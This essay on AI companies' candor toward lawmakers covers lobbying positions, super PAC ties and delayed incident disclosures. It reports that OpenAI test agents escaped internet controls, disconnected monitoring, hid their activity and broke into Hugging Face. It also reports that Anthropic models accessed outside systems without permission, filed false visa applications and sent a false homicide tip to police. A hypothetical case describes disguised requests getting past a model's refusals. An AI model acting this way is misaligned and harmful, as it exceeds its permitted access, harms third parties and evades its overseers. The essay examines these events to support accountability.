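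Altman's post was therefore probably accurate about the October letter, but it could easily mislead. A reader who learned that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres might conclude that it did not want public money for them, which the tax credit would have provided. The credit is worth 35% of a qualifying investment, and Lehane told the White House that OpenAI's Stargate project would bring over $400 billion of investment in three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion. The real figure would be lower, since some costs would not qualify and part of the money would go to the partners that own the buildings, but the credit was still worth mentioning in the post.

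An earlier letter is harder to reconcile with the post. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), OpenAI asked the same White House office in March 2025 for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to help companies building AI infrastructure, which naturally includes data centres. A loan is not a guarantee, and OpenAI may have dropped the idea by November, but Altman could have said so.

In January 2026 Warren wrote to Altman with a better objection than her first. She noted that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for the AI industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide support. She asked under what circumstances the company would seek or accept government help of any kind. Both of OpenAI's letters were public, so the company had not hidden its requests from officials, but people who read only the denial could have been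 misled.

### Leading the Future

In a post on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it does not fund or direct Leading the Future, the super PAC that its president, Greg Brockman, helps to finance, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Some of its employees had complained to the global affairs team about the connection, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

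Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given the super PAC $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up the super PAC and Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer also reported that people in policy circles believed Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

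The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When a reporter later asked who did what, he replied that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat.

Both organisations rejected this. Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. It added that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up, as he had said before, but was not currently involved.

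These statements could all be honest. Leading the Future pays for Build American AI, so Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's money. Leamer also said he did not handle relations with the funders, so he is a weak source on how much say they had. A payment from the company, or a message from Lehane approving an advertisement after the launch, would refute OpenAI's account. Transformer reported neither.

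OpenAI's June post still left out facts that a congressional office would want to know. One OpenAI researcher welcomed the post as something to show congressional staff. It said the company had no "visibility" into the super PAC's operations. Readers would probably not have guessed from this that OpenAI's president was one of the group's largest donors, or that the company's head of global affairs had helped the group get started. Lehane had told reporters about his early advice, so the facts were available elsewhere, but OpenAI could have included them in the post in two sentences.

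In the same post, OpenAI wrote that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X. This does not make OpenAI responsible for the accounts, but Brockman could press the group to follow his company's standard, and officials could reasonably ask whether he has done so.

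### From SB 3444 to SB 315

Over a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as much stronger. Some employees had told the company they were disappointed that it supported SB 3444. The legislature passed SB 315.

The order of events suggests that criticism had some influence, but it does not show whether OpenAI changed its mind about liability or decided that the first bill was damaging its reputation too much. Either would be a legitimate reason to withdraw. The difference matters to legislators elsewhere because a company that still wants a liability shield may ask another state or Congress for one. If OpenAI sought the same protection again while citing SB 315 as proof that it supports regulation, officials could fairly call that a contradiction.

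Leading the Future and Build American AI shifted toward supporting state AI laws at about the same time. In 2025 they spent $10 million on a campaign for a federal law overriding such laws. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Leading the Future, a super PAC, endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI directs the super PAC, because the groups were responding to the same politics as OpenAI, and a bill is easy to endorse once it has passed. Leading the Future also has not followed OpenAI in everything, since it still backs candidates who oppose strict regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders have each given it $25 million, as much as the Brockmans, and another group that the firm backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

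### Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Journalists have looked much harder for gaps at OpenAI than at its competitors. OpenAI made unusually broad public calls for regulation, and the EU happened to release the company's letters. The thinner record for other developers is weak evidence that they behave better.

Microsoft changed its position on licensing much as Altman did. Its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, proposed licences for the most capable models. Two years later its president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman and told Cruz that the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation. Commentators paid far less attention to his answer than to Altman's. Smith still favoured a lightweight approach to regulation, and told Senator Todd Young that the United States could not influence other countries' rules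 if it did nothing. As with Altman, support for a narrow licensing scheme might be consistent with opposition to broad pre-approval, but Smith did not draw that distinction for Cruz.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the *Financial Times* in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Google later lobbied to reduce the AI Act's burden on large developers and opposed SB 1047. Neither conflicted with Pichai's statement, which was so general that it committed Google to very little. In Europe, Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose to put AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than the developers. That position is specific enough for officials to examine, and they can see that it would shift costs away from Google.

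**Meta** has given critics less of a gap to point to. It opposed SB 1047 in its own name and pays for its own super PACs, so it cannot attribute their messages to other donors. It is unclear whether the super PACs' advertisements make the same arguments that Meta's lobbyists make to lawmakers in private, because no released documents allow a comparison like the one TIME made.

Anthropic supports regulation in general and has tried to narrow particular bills. Its first letter on SB 1047 was public and listed the changes that would win its support, so the company was openly disagreeing about how to regulate.

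Anthropic's political spending deserves the same questions as OpenAI's. Anthropic itself gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action, whereas Brockman donated to Leading the Future as an individual, so Anthropic's formal link to its proxy group is closer than OpenAI's. Anthropic could not deny funding the group, and it would bear more responsibility if the group misled voters or officials. The group's opposition to freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards is consistent with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. There is little public evidence of how much say Anthropic has over the group's choice of candidates or advertisements.

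The record is even thinner for **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, because almost nothing is public about what its representatives have told lawmakers. In one post on X in August 2024, Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, which set him apart from most of the industry. An official who wanted to rely on that post would have to ask xAI whether it agreed.

Trade associations make all these comparisons harder. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice, which opposed SB 1047, but both companies also opposed the bill, so NetChoice's letter revealed no gap. OpenAI and Microsoft belong to The Software Alliance. If an association opposes a bill that one of its members has endorsed, the member may have argued against the letter and lost, or it may have been glad to let the association object. Officials cannot tell which from a membership list, but the member could easily tell them. Some voluntary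 codes go further and ask companies to make sure their lobbying matches their public positions.

### Federal rules in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on federal rules than they were during the fight over SB 1047. In 2024, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the gravest risks instead of California. In 2026, it suggested that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could set the standard for federal law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states write the rules first and Congress adopts them nationally. Anthropic has preferred federal rules since 2024, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect the federal government to agree on any in time.

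Both positions leave open what states could do after Congress acts. Congress could copy SB 53 and let states add stricter rules, or copy it and override every state law on the subject. "Reverse federalism" fits either outcome, and so does support for federal law with "adequate" safeguards unless "adequate" is defined. This ambiguity is material to any senator drafting a preemption clause, because each company could lobby for either version and claim to have been consistent. The senator should ask both companies whether they would oppose a federal bill that matched SB 53 but barred states from going further.

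When a company has changed its position on such a question, its witness should tell the committee what the earlier position was, whether any of it still stands, and why it changed. The explanation should be specific enough for someone to check, and it should mention any change in the company's commercial interests. The company does not need to apologize for the change. People ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and a witness who feared ridicule for doing so would have a reason to defend outdated views. The written statement is the best place for the explanation because it reaches committee staff before the hearing, and a senator with five minutes for questions may not know what the witness said two years earlier.

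Altman could have met this standard in 2025 with a few sentences. He might have told Cruz that in 2023 he had proposed licences for the most powerful models, and that he still wanted them for systems near AGI. Cruz could have used that answer to write a narrow rule. Or Altman might have said that a particular experience had since persuaded him licences would do more harm than good, and Cruz could have asked about it.

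The same duty applies when the facts change, even if the company's opinions have not. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether companies would use AI to capture people's attention for profit. Altman said he thought other companies were already using AI to predict which advertisements people would like, but that OpenAI had no advertising business and was not trying to make people use ChatGPT more. That was true at the time. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would begin testing advertisements in some versions of ChatGPT, as Senator Warren's office noted. Hawley had asked because advertising gives a company a reason to hold its users' attention, so OpenAI should have told him in writing that his question now applied to its own product.

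## Unanswered questions and late disclosure to lawmakers

Altman's 2023 answer to Hawley became outdated when OpenAI began testing advertisements, but that did not make it a lie. A lawmaker who accuses a company of keeping something back may mean that it failed to correct an old answer, as in that case, or that it never volunteered a fact, did not answer a question, or refused to appear. Each failure breaches a separate duty, so a company can meet one duty while breaching another.

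### Four duties

The table applies each duty to Northmere, whose chief executive has told the senator that the model refused all 200 plainly worded requests.

| Duty | What would breach it | What might excuse Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| To volunteer a material fact | Northmere knows that 30 disguised requests worked and lets the senator vote without hearing about them | Staff saw the results that morning and have not checked them |
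| To answer a question | The senator asks how many disguised requests worked, and Northmere describes its safety team | None for the number, but Northmere can withhold the wording of the requests |
| To correct an earlier answer | Northmere finds that a scoring error hid five successes among the 200, and does not tell the senator | It is still rerunning the tests, and has warned the senator that the figure is in doubt |
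| To appear | The committee invites the chief executive, who declines and offers no substitute | The invitation came two days before the hearing, and Northmere proposes another date |

The duty to answer is easier to defend than the duty to volunteer. A company may honestly fail to see that a fact matters to a bill, but a written question about that fact removes the doubt. If the company does not want to answer, it should refuse openly. A senator who reads "we will not give that number" knows what is missing and can ask someone else or seek a subpoena. If the company answers a different question, a busy aide may not notice that the original one went unanswered.

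An unfinished investigation is often a good reason to delay an answer, because early accounts of an accident tend to contain mistakes. A company need not give conclusions it has not reached, but it should still report the facts it has confirmed. It can label other findings as provisional and say when it expects to know more.

Security can justify leaving out a working method of attack or the name of an organisation whose systems are still vulnerable, but it rarely justifies leaving out a date or a total. A company can also show sensitive material to a few officials confidentially. Privacy is a reason to remove the names of users and victims from a record, but only sometimes to withhold the whole record.

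Litigation is the most awkward excuse for withholding information from lawmakers. A plaintiff may use anything a company tells Congress, so the company's lawyers will usually want it to say little. Companies have no right against self-incrimination in the United States, so Northmere could not invoke it, though its chief executive might be able to. A pending lawsuit is a fair reason not to argue about blame in front of a committee, but a weaker reason to withhold the date staff first noticed a problem, since a court would probably make the company disclose that anyway.

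### OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that AI agents it was testing were responsible. Ten days later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked the company for a briefing.

On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a longer request to Altman from 29 House members, led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They asked 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and wanted OpenAI to publish its logs of what the agents had done. They gave the company two weeks.

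OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and replied to the members on 31 August, a week after their deadline. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI told them it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", would watch its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. It did not send the logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its technical report.

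On 2 September, Casar (2026) told Altman that the reply was "insufficient" and listed nine matters it had left open. OpenAI had referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports. Citing documents is reasonable if they contain the answers, but Casar complained that these often did not. The table lists four of the August questions with the answers he found.

| Question from the House members | OpenAI's answer, according to Casar |
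|---|---|
| About how many times had models reached the open internet from a training or test environment without permission? | A footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", without describing or counting them |
| What happened in each reported case of disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests? | No OpenAI document described, confirmed or denied the cases |
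| How had OpenAI classified the models under its own safety policy, on what date, and were the required safeguards in place? | No answer |
| Had OpenAI shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency? | It named no agency |

Rep. Casar is not a neutral judge of the reply, because he is a critic of OpenAI and wanted tighter rules on the industry. But his office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), links to the reply, so readers can check his list against it.

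The missing classification is the hardest of the four to excuse. OpenAI makes those classifications itself, so it did not need an investigation to find the answer, and a risk level and a date would not help an attacker. If the company had never classified the experimental model, it could have said so in one sentence.

OpenAI has a better defense for not giving the number of earlier escapes. Counting them means searching a huge number of records, and the company may not have finished by the end of August. It could still have given a minimum, explained how much it had searched and set a date for providing the rest. Casar did at least learn from the footnote that there had been earlier escapes.

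OpenAI may not have told any law enforcement agency, or it may have told one that wanted the matter kept quiet. An official would draw very different conclusions in each case. The company could have said that it could not discuss contacts with investigators, which would have made clear that it was declining to answer.

Some of Casar's complaints had less to do with candor, such as his objection that OpenAI had not committed to safeguards that would guarantee no recurrence. No developer could honestly promise that, so a candid answer would have been to say no and describe the remaining risk. By Casar's account, OpenAI said nothing on the point, which spared it an embarrassing admission but left the members without its estimate of the danger.

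The logs might contain stolen passwords, other companies' data or methods that someone could reuse. Those are strong reasons to refuse the members' request to publish them in full, but weaker reasons not to show congressional staff an edited version in private. OpenAI had already given six days of supervised access to outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. Casar complained that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not see all the models' output.

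### Warnings from before July

Casar also accused OpenAI of understating the size of the incident. Later reports showed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued both times.

These facts were material to lawmakers, who had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days of OpenAI's disclosure. A company that missed several warnings over six weeks needs different rules from one that had a single unforeseeable accident.

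It is less clear that OpenAI deliberately withheld this information. According to OpenAI's report, as summarised in Casar's (2026) letter to Anthropic, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May, but its significance was not escalated. The people who wrote the July statement may therefore not have known about it. After a breach this serious, though, they had good reason to search for earlier signs, and they could have told Congress that the search was under way. OpenAI published much of the information itself five weeks after its first disclosure.

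Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and taken steps to cut off access. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the company had realised that its agents might be using other sites, and why it had not disclosed this. He requested a list of every similar incident, to be provided by 24 September. He also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

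If the researchers are right about June, an unfinished investigation doesn't explain the silence well, because somebody at OpenAI understood the problem well enough to act on it. The silence could still be innocent if an engineer saw odd traffic to an obscure website and blocked it as a matter of routine, without reading the posts or telling anyone senior. Internal messages from June would probably show which happened.

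Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate subcommittee, in a letter that Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates to 9 September. His questions therefore fall more clearly under the false statements statute than Casar's do. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report and asked for internal communications and technical records by 1 October.

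ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as responding that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". Hawley complained about what that report omitted, so referring to it again does not answer him. But the spokesperson was speaking to journalists in the first days of the inquiry, and it would be unfair to judge the statement as the company's formal reply.

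### Altman's absence from the 30 September hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. He said that he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing. It also said it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers.

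Five days is short notice for a chief executive, especially since Senate witnesses must generally file a written statement beforehand. That would excuse Altman's absence on that date but would not excuse OpenAI from giving evidence. The company could have proposed a later hearing or sent whoever ran the tests, who would have known more about them than Altman. The statement quoted by Roll Call mentioned neither option.

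The private meetings are evidence that OpenAI was not avoiding Congress, but they are a poor substitute for testimony because members who attend different meetings may hear different accounts and have no transcripts to compare.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack the day before the hearing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A lawyer might well have advised Altman not to testify that week, but the statement in Roll Call did not cite litigation, and the invitation came before the suit.

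No one from OpenAI appeared, so the senators relied on outsiders. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave them detailed evidence of how many agents had taken part and how they had tried to hide what they were doing, and he had no reason to protect the company. He was much less able to explain why the tests had continued after the warnings, or when OpenAI's leaders had learned of them. Only the company could answer those questions with authority, and they bore directly on Hawley's plan to make developers liable for reckless design.

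### Anthropic's fourth incident

Casar applied the same standard to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had begun the review that found these incidents. On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter with 17 questions for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many were the same as those for Altman, including whether there had been any other incidents.

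Anthropic replied on the 24 August deadline, a week before OpenAI. Casar judged this reply insufficient too. He said that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. It had not told him how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

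On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in January. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed other tests in which models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident when it searched the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

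Anthropic mostly handled this correction as it should have. It gave the new total, explained why the old one was wrong and described how it had looked for more cases. It is unclear when in August it found the gap. If it already knew on 24 August, it should have warned Casar in its reply that three might not be the final number, even though it had not yet found a fourth case. If it found out in the last week of the month, a correction by 9 September was reasonably quick.

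A blog post may not reach the lawmaker who asked. A lawmaker who asks a question in writing should get the correction in writing. The 22 members who signed Casar's letter to Anthropic should not have had to follow the company's website to learn that the count had changed.

### Anthropic and the government websites

A month later Anthropic faced a complaint about timing. On 9 October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, some involving websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The company considered them much less severe than the four earlier incidents. The two accounts are consistent, because the September statement had ruled out only cases of "similar or worse severity", but a reader in September could easily have concluded that the search had found nothing else.

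*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports further details from a State Department official, who said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

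According to the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told federal officials on Thursday 8 October and published its account the next day. In between, or possibly just before, Amodei attended a gathering of AI executives with President Trump and did not mention them. "They were hiding the ball," an unnamed official said in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and was working with the task force on a process for reporting incidents.

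The official's accusation fits only if Amodei knew about the visa applications by the time of the executives' White House meeting on 29 September, and nothing public establishes that. Anthropic's staff found the applications in "late September", which could mean before or after the meeting. If they had not yet found them, Amodei had nothing to disclose, and if they had found them but not told Amodei, the failure was one of internal communication.

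If Amodei did know, the information was material to the gathering. Roll Call reported that the executives signed a commitment to safety values there, including layers of controls and audits. Officials deciding how far to rely on voluntary promises would have wanted to know that one company's model had just been filing false applications with the State Department.

Anthropic's excuse has some merit, because a model's records can be hard to interpret and a company that reports every suspicion within hours will send agencies many false alarms. But the State Department could have searched its own files for the applications before the review was finished, if Anthropic had given it a few dates and warned that the facts were provisional. The police had an even stronger interest in early notice, because officers may waste time on a false homicide tip or suspect the wrong person.

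The delay lasted about one to two and a half weeks. Anthropic may have thought this pace normal, since in 2024 it had asked California to give developers 15 days to report safety incidents. But the task force told companies that they must disclose incidents "immediately" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

Anthropic has a better defence for what it left out of its public account. It did not name the organisations because doing so might have exposed weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. Candor towards officials does not require a company to publish everything it tells them. The task force, however, demanded full transparency to the public as well as to the affected agencies, which would be hard to reconcile with an agency's request to stay anonymous.

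### OpenAI and the Canadian government

A Canadian case shows that appearing before officials promptly may not satisfy them. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the *Miami Herald*, its employees had debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided not to after considering whether her activity posed an imminent and serious risk. The public learned of the debate from *The Wall Street Journal*.

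Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain the company's safety protocols and its threshold for reporting a threat, according to Osman (2026) in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The team met him and other ministers on 24 February. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later thanked him in a letter for a "frank discussion". Solomon, however, told reporters that "of course a failure" had occurred, Taylor (2026) reported in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*.

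OpenAI met with ministers privately rather than testifying before a parliamentary committee, so there is no transcript for comparing questions with answers. Solomon also seems to have been disappointed mainly by the changes OpenAI proposed. A company can tell a minister everything it knows and still propose changes the minister considers too weak.

The decision in June not to alert the police was not a breach of candor towards officials either. The duty to warn police about a dangerous person protects potential victims, and it would exist even if no government were considering rules for AI. Privacy is a major concern in such decisions, because a company that reported every violent conversation would expose many harmless users to the police. Altman nevertheless apologised in April for not alerting them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient"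 (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The duties to appear and to answer became more relevant after the shooting. In March the province's chief coroner announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI. Depner (2026) reported that Niki Sharma, the attorney general, hoped OpenAI would take part and share whatever it knew. By then the case for privacy was much weaker, because the user was dead, the company's decision was public, and OpenAI could remove other people's details from its records before handing them over. The coroner would need to know what the employees had seen in June and why the company had decided against calling the police.

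## The argument for a stricter duty of candor towards officials

The lawmakers who questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 wanted more than truthful answers, and American law mostly does not entitle them to more. If the companies owed it anyway, the reason must be a moral one. One argument for such a duty has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials decide about AI on behalf of people who bear the risk without having agreed to it.
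2. Officials depend on developers for material facts that they cannot check.
3. Developers know this, and invite officials to rely on them by appearing as experts.
4. Someone who invites others to rely on private knowledge in a high-stakes decision must not exploit that reliance by leaving things out.
5. Developers therefore owe officials the material facts that count against their own position, and owe officials more than they owe a general audience.

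Premises 1 to 3 are factual and may hold for some statements but not others, so the duty could be strong in a technical briefing and weak in an advertisement. Premise 4 is a moral principle and needs a different kind of defence.

### People who did not agree to the risk

If Northmere's model helps an intruder shut down a water utility, many of the people without water will never have used the model or heard of the company. A business that distrusts Northmere can buy from someone else, but the utility's customers cannot opt out of the effects of the senator's vote. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote, in a passage reproduced in a 2011 blog post, *toward ethics of expertise*, that expert opinion "alters many people's lives without their knowledge, much less their consent".

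Voters do not agree to let a witness mislead a senator just by electing that senator to weigh risks for them, even if they know that some decisions will turn out badly. Children and people in other countries where the same model is sold cannot vote in the election at all.

The premise also applies to many other industries. A carmaker or a builder seeking planning permission asks officials to accept risks on other people's behalf, but people don't usually think a builder has to volunteer damaging facts to the council. Defenders of the argument should accept the comparison, since its premises aren't specific to AI. But the council can send a surveyor to inspect the site, so it depends much less on what the builder tells it than officials depend on what an AI developer tells them.

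Rules can also harm people without their consent, as when a senator's vote delays a model that would have helped doctors find a treatment for their patients. Facts that would reassure officials about a model can therefore be material too.

### What officials cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains that laypeople often have to take an expert's word because they have not done the research behind a claim and may be unable to do it, judge the expert's evidence, or even understand it. He argues that believing the claim can still be rational if there is good reason to think the expert has done the work. But that reason adds nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. If a senator believes Northmere because it employs good researchers, that belief is no more reliable than what those researchers found and the company passed on.

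Hardwig's layperson can check one expert by asking others, although this only moves the dependence to someone else. The senator cannot do this because Northmere has not shown its results to anyone, though plenty of outside researchers could interpret them. The senator lacks access as well as training, and no amount of study would provide access. Published research is different, because universities and civil society groups supply it more readily than businesses do, as Tran and colleagues found.

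Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers must rely on experts, and that telling each of them to master every complex field would not solve the problem. Willard also sees a drawback, because deferring to an authority tends to end the debate.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them in Europe. They gave each interviewee a list of methods companies might use to influence AI policy and asked which mattered most. In nine interviews the experts picked out "information management", which usually meant that companies withheld important facts about their systems or how they built them. One interviewee said that industry also selects favourable examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that rules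 are less necessary.

A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared arguing with them on those terms to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. "It feels like you're just losing," the staffer said. The staffer also recalled a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Anyone who needed the witnesses' expertise would probably have struggled to tell the two apart.

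The study offers stronger evidence that companies hold facts officials lack than that they have misled officials. Several of its examples concern what companies told the public, such as how little OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. An interviewee mentioned "stonewalling or slow-walking" of official inquiries, but only as something developers could do. The researchers also did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the companies could not give their side. Casar's published exchanges with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are more direct evidence of unanswered questions.

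Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, meaning bent it towards private interests at the public's expense. But *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Premise 2 does not depend on who is right, because a senator who votes with complete independence can still lack a fact about Northmere's tests.

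Hardwig himself supplies the best objection to the premise. He allows that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. Everyone knows Northmere has a stake, so perhaps a sensible senator would not rely on it. But a senator who disbelieves Northmere still does not know about the 30 disguised requests that worked. The senator can place less confidence in what the company says but often cannot work out what it left out, as the disclosure models showed.

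Hardwig adds that bias matters less among fellow experts, because they can test a colleague's arguments and will detect cheating. That safeguard also fails when the results are secret.

Officials also rely on developers' judgment of how good safety tests are. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) compared how companies describe these tests to different audiences. Anthropic's safety policy describes tests as giving "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed". In policy submissions, both companies have called the science of testing "nascent". Anthropic told California in 2024 that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two descriptions together favour voluntary rules, because they make the tests sound rigorous enough for companies to govern themselves but too new to write into law.

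The two descriptions can both be true. A test in which a model does something dangerous is strong evidence of danger, but a clean result may prove very little. A company might also sensibly act on a test that it would not want written into a statute for ten years. Yew and Judge acknowledge that a measure can protect people while also helping a company avoid regulation, and they do not argue that safety techniques fail. Candor would require giving both descriptions to the same official. If Northmere cites its tests to show that a bill is unnecessary, it should say in the same letter how much those tests can miss.

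Government testing bodies have made officials less dependent on developers for information since 2023, though unevenly. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Now Institute's *recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats these agreements as a sign that officials were deferring to industry's expertise. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that the center would handle government reviews of models. By then the National Security Agency was using an advanced model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. An agency that uses a model itself can learn a good deal about what it can do without taking the developer's word.

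Legislators gain less from this. Yew and Judge quote a report saying that Britain's testing institute "often does not publicly disclose the results of its evaluations", for reasons of security and intellectual property. A senator who cannot see an agency's findings has to trust the agency, which is still better than trusting the developer, since the agency is not selling the model.

Testing a model also cannot show what happened inside the company that built it. For example, no agency could have learned by examining a finished model that OpenAI's agents got past the company's internet controls in May 2026, or that OpenAI continued its tests after two later warnings. Premise 2 has therefore weakened for the abilities of models that governments have tested, but it is about as strong as ever for internal incidents, unreleased models and a company's plans.

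### Appearing as an expert

Officials often approach AI developers first. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise and turn to the companies that have it, although these companies are "not disinterested". If the senator summoned Northmere, it seems odd to say that Northmere invited reliance.

But although officials ask a company to speak, the company chooses whether to ask them to believe it. Northmere's chief executive does so by answering as an authority on the company's own tests. The executive could instead decline the question or make clear that the answer is an argument. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, the experts thought that being seen as an authority gave industry influence over policy. One described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that the "builders" are not worried because they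 really understand AI. A company that argues like this wants officials to believe it because of what it knows. Industry lobbyists have also described teaching lawmakers about the technology as their main work, and people rely more on a teacher than on a salesman.

In *Toward an ethics of expertise*, Hardwig argues that professionals' special responsibilities come mainly from the position that their presumed expertise gives them. On this view, a developer that accepts the standing of an expert before a committee takes on some of an expert's obligations, even without a signed agreement.

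Developers also know what officials value. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. This suggests that officials often resist commenters' requests, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore the information in comments, since an agency may leave a rule unchanged because of a reassuring figure that a commenter supplied.

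A more philosophical objection is that lobbying is like poker, where everyone expects bluffing and nobody is entitled to complain. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin discusses such situations in her 2014 book *Speech Matters*. She argues that lies are distinctively wrong because they misuse the means by which people reliably inform one another. According to Simpson's review of the book, Shiffrin also recognises a "justified suspended context", in which there is good reason to drop the usual presumption that people are speaking truthfully. Her central case is a murderer at the door who asks where the intended victim is hiding.

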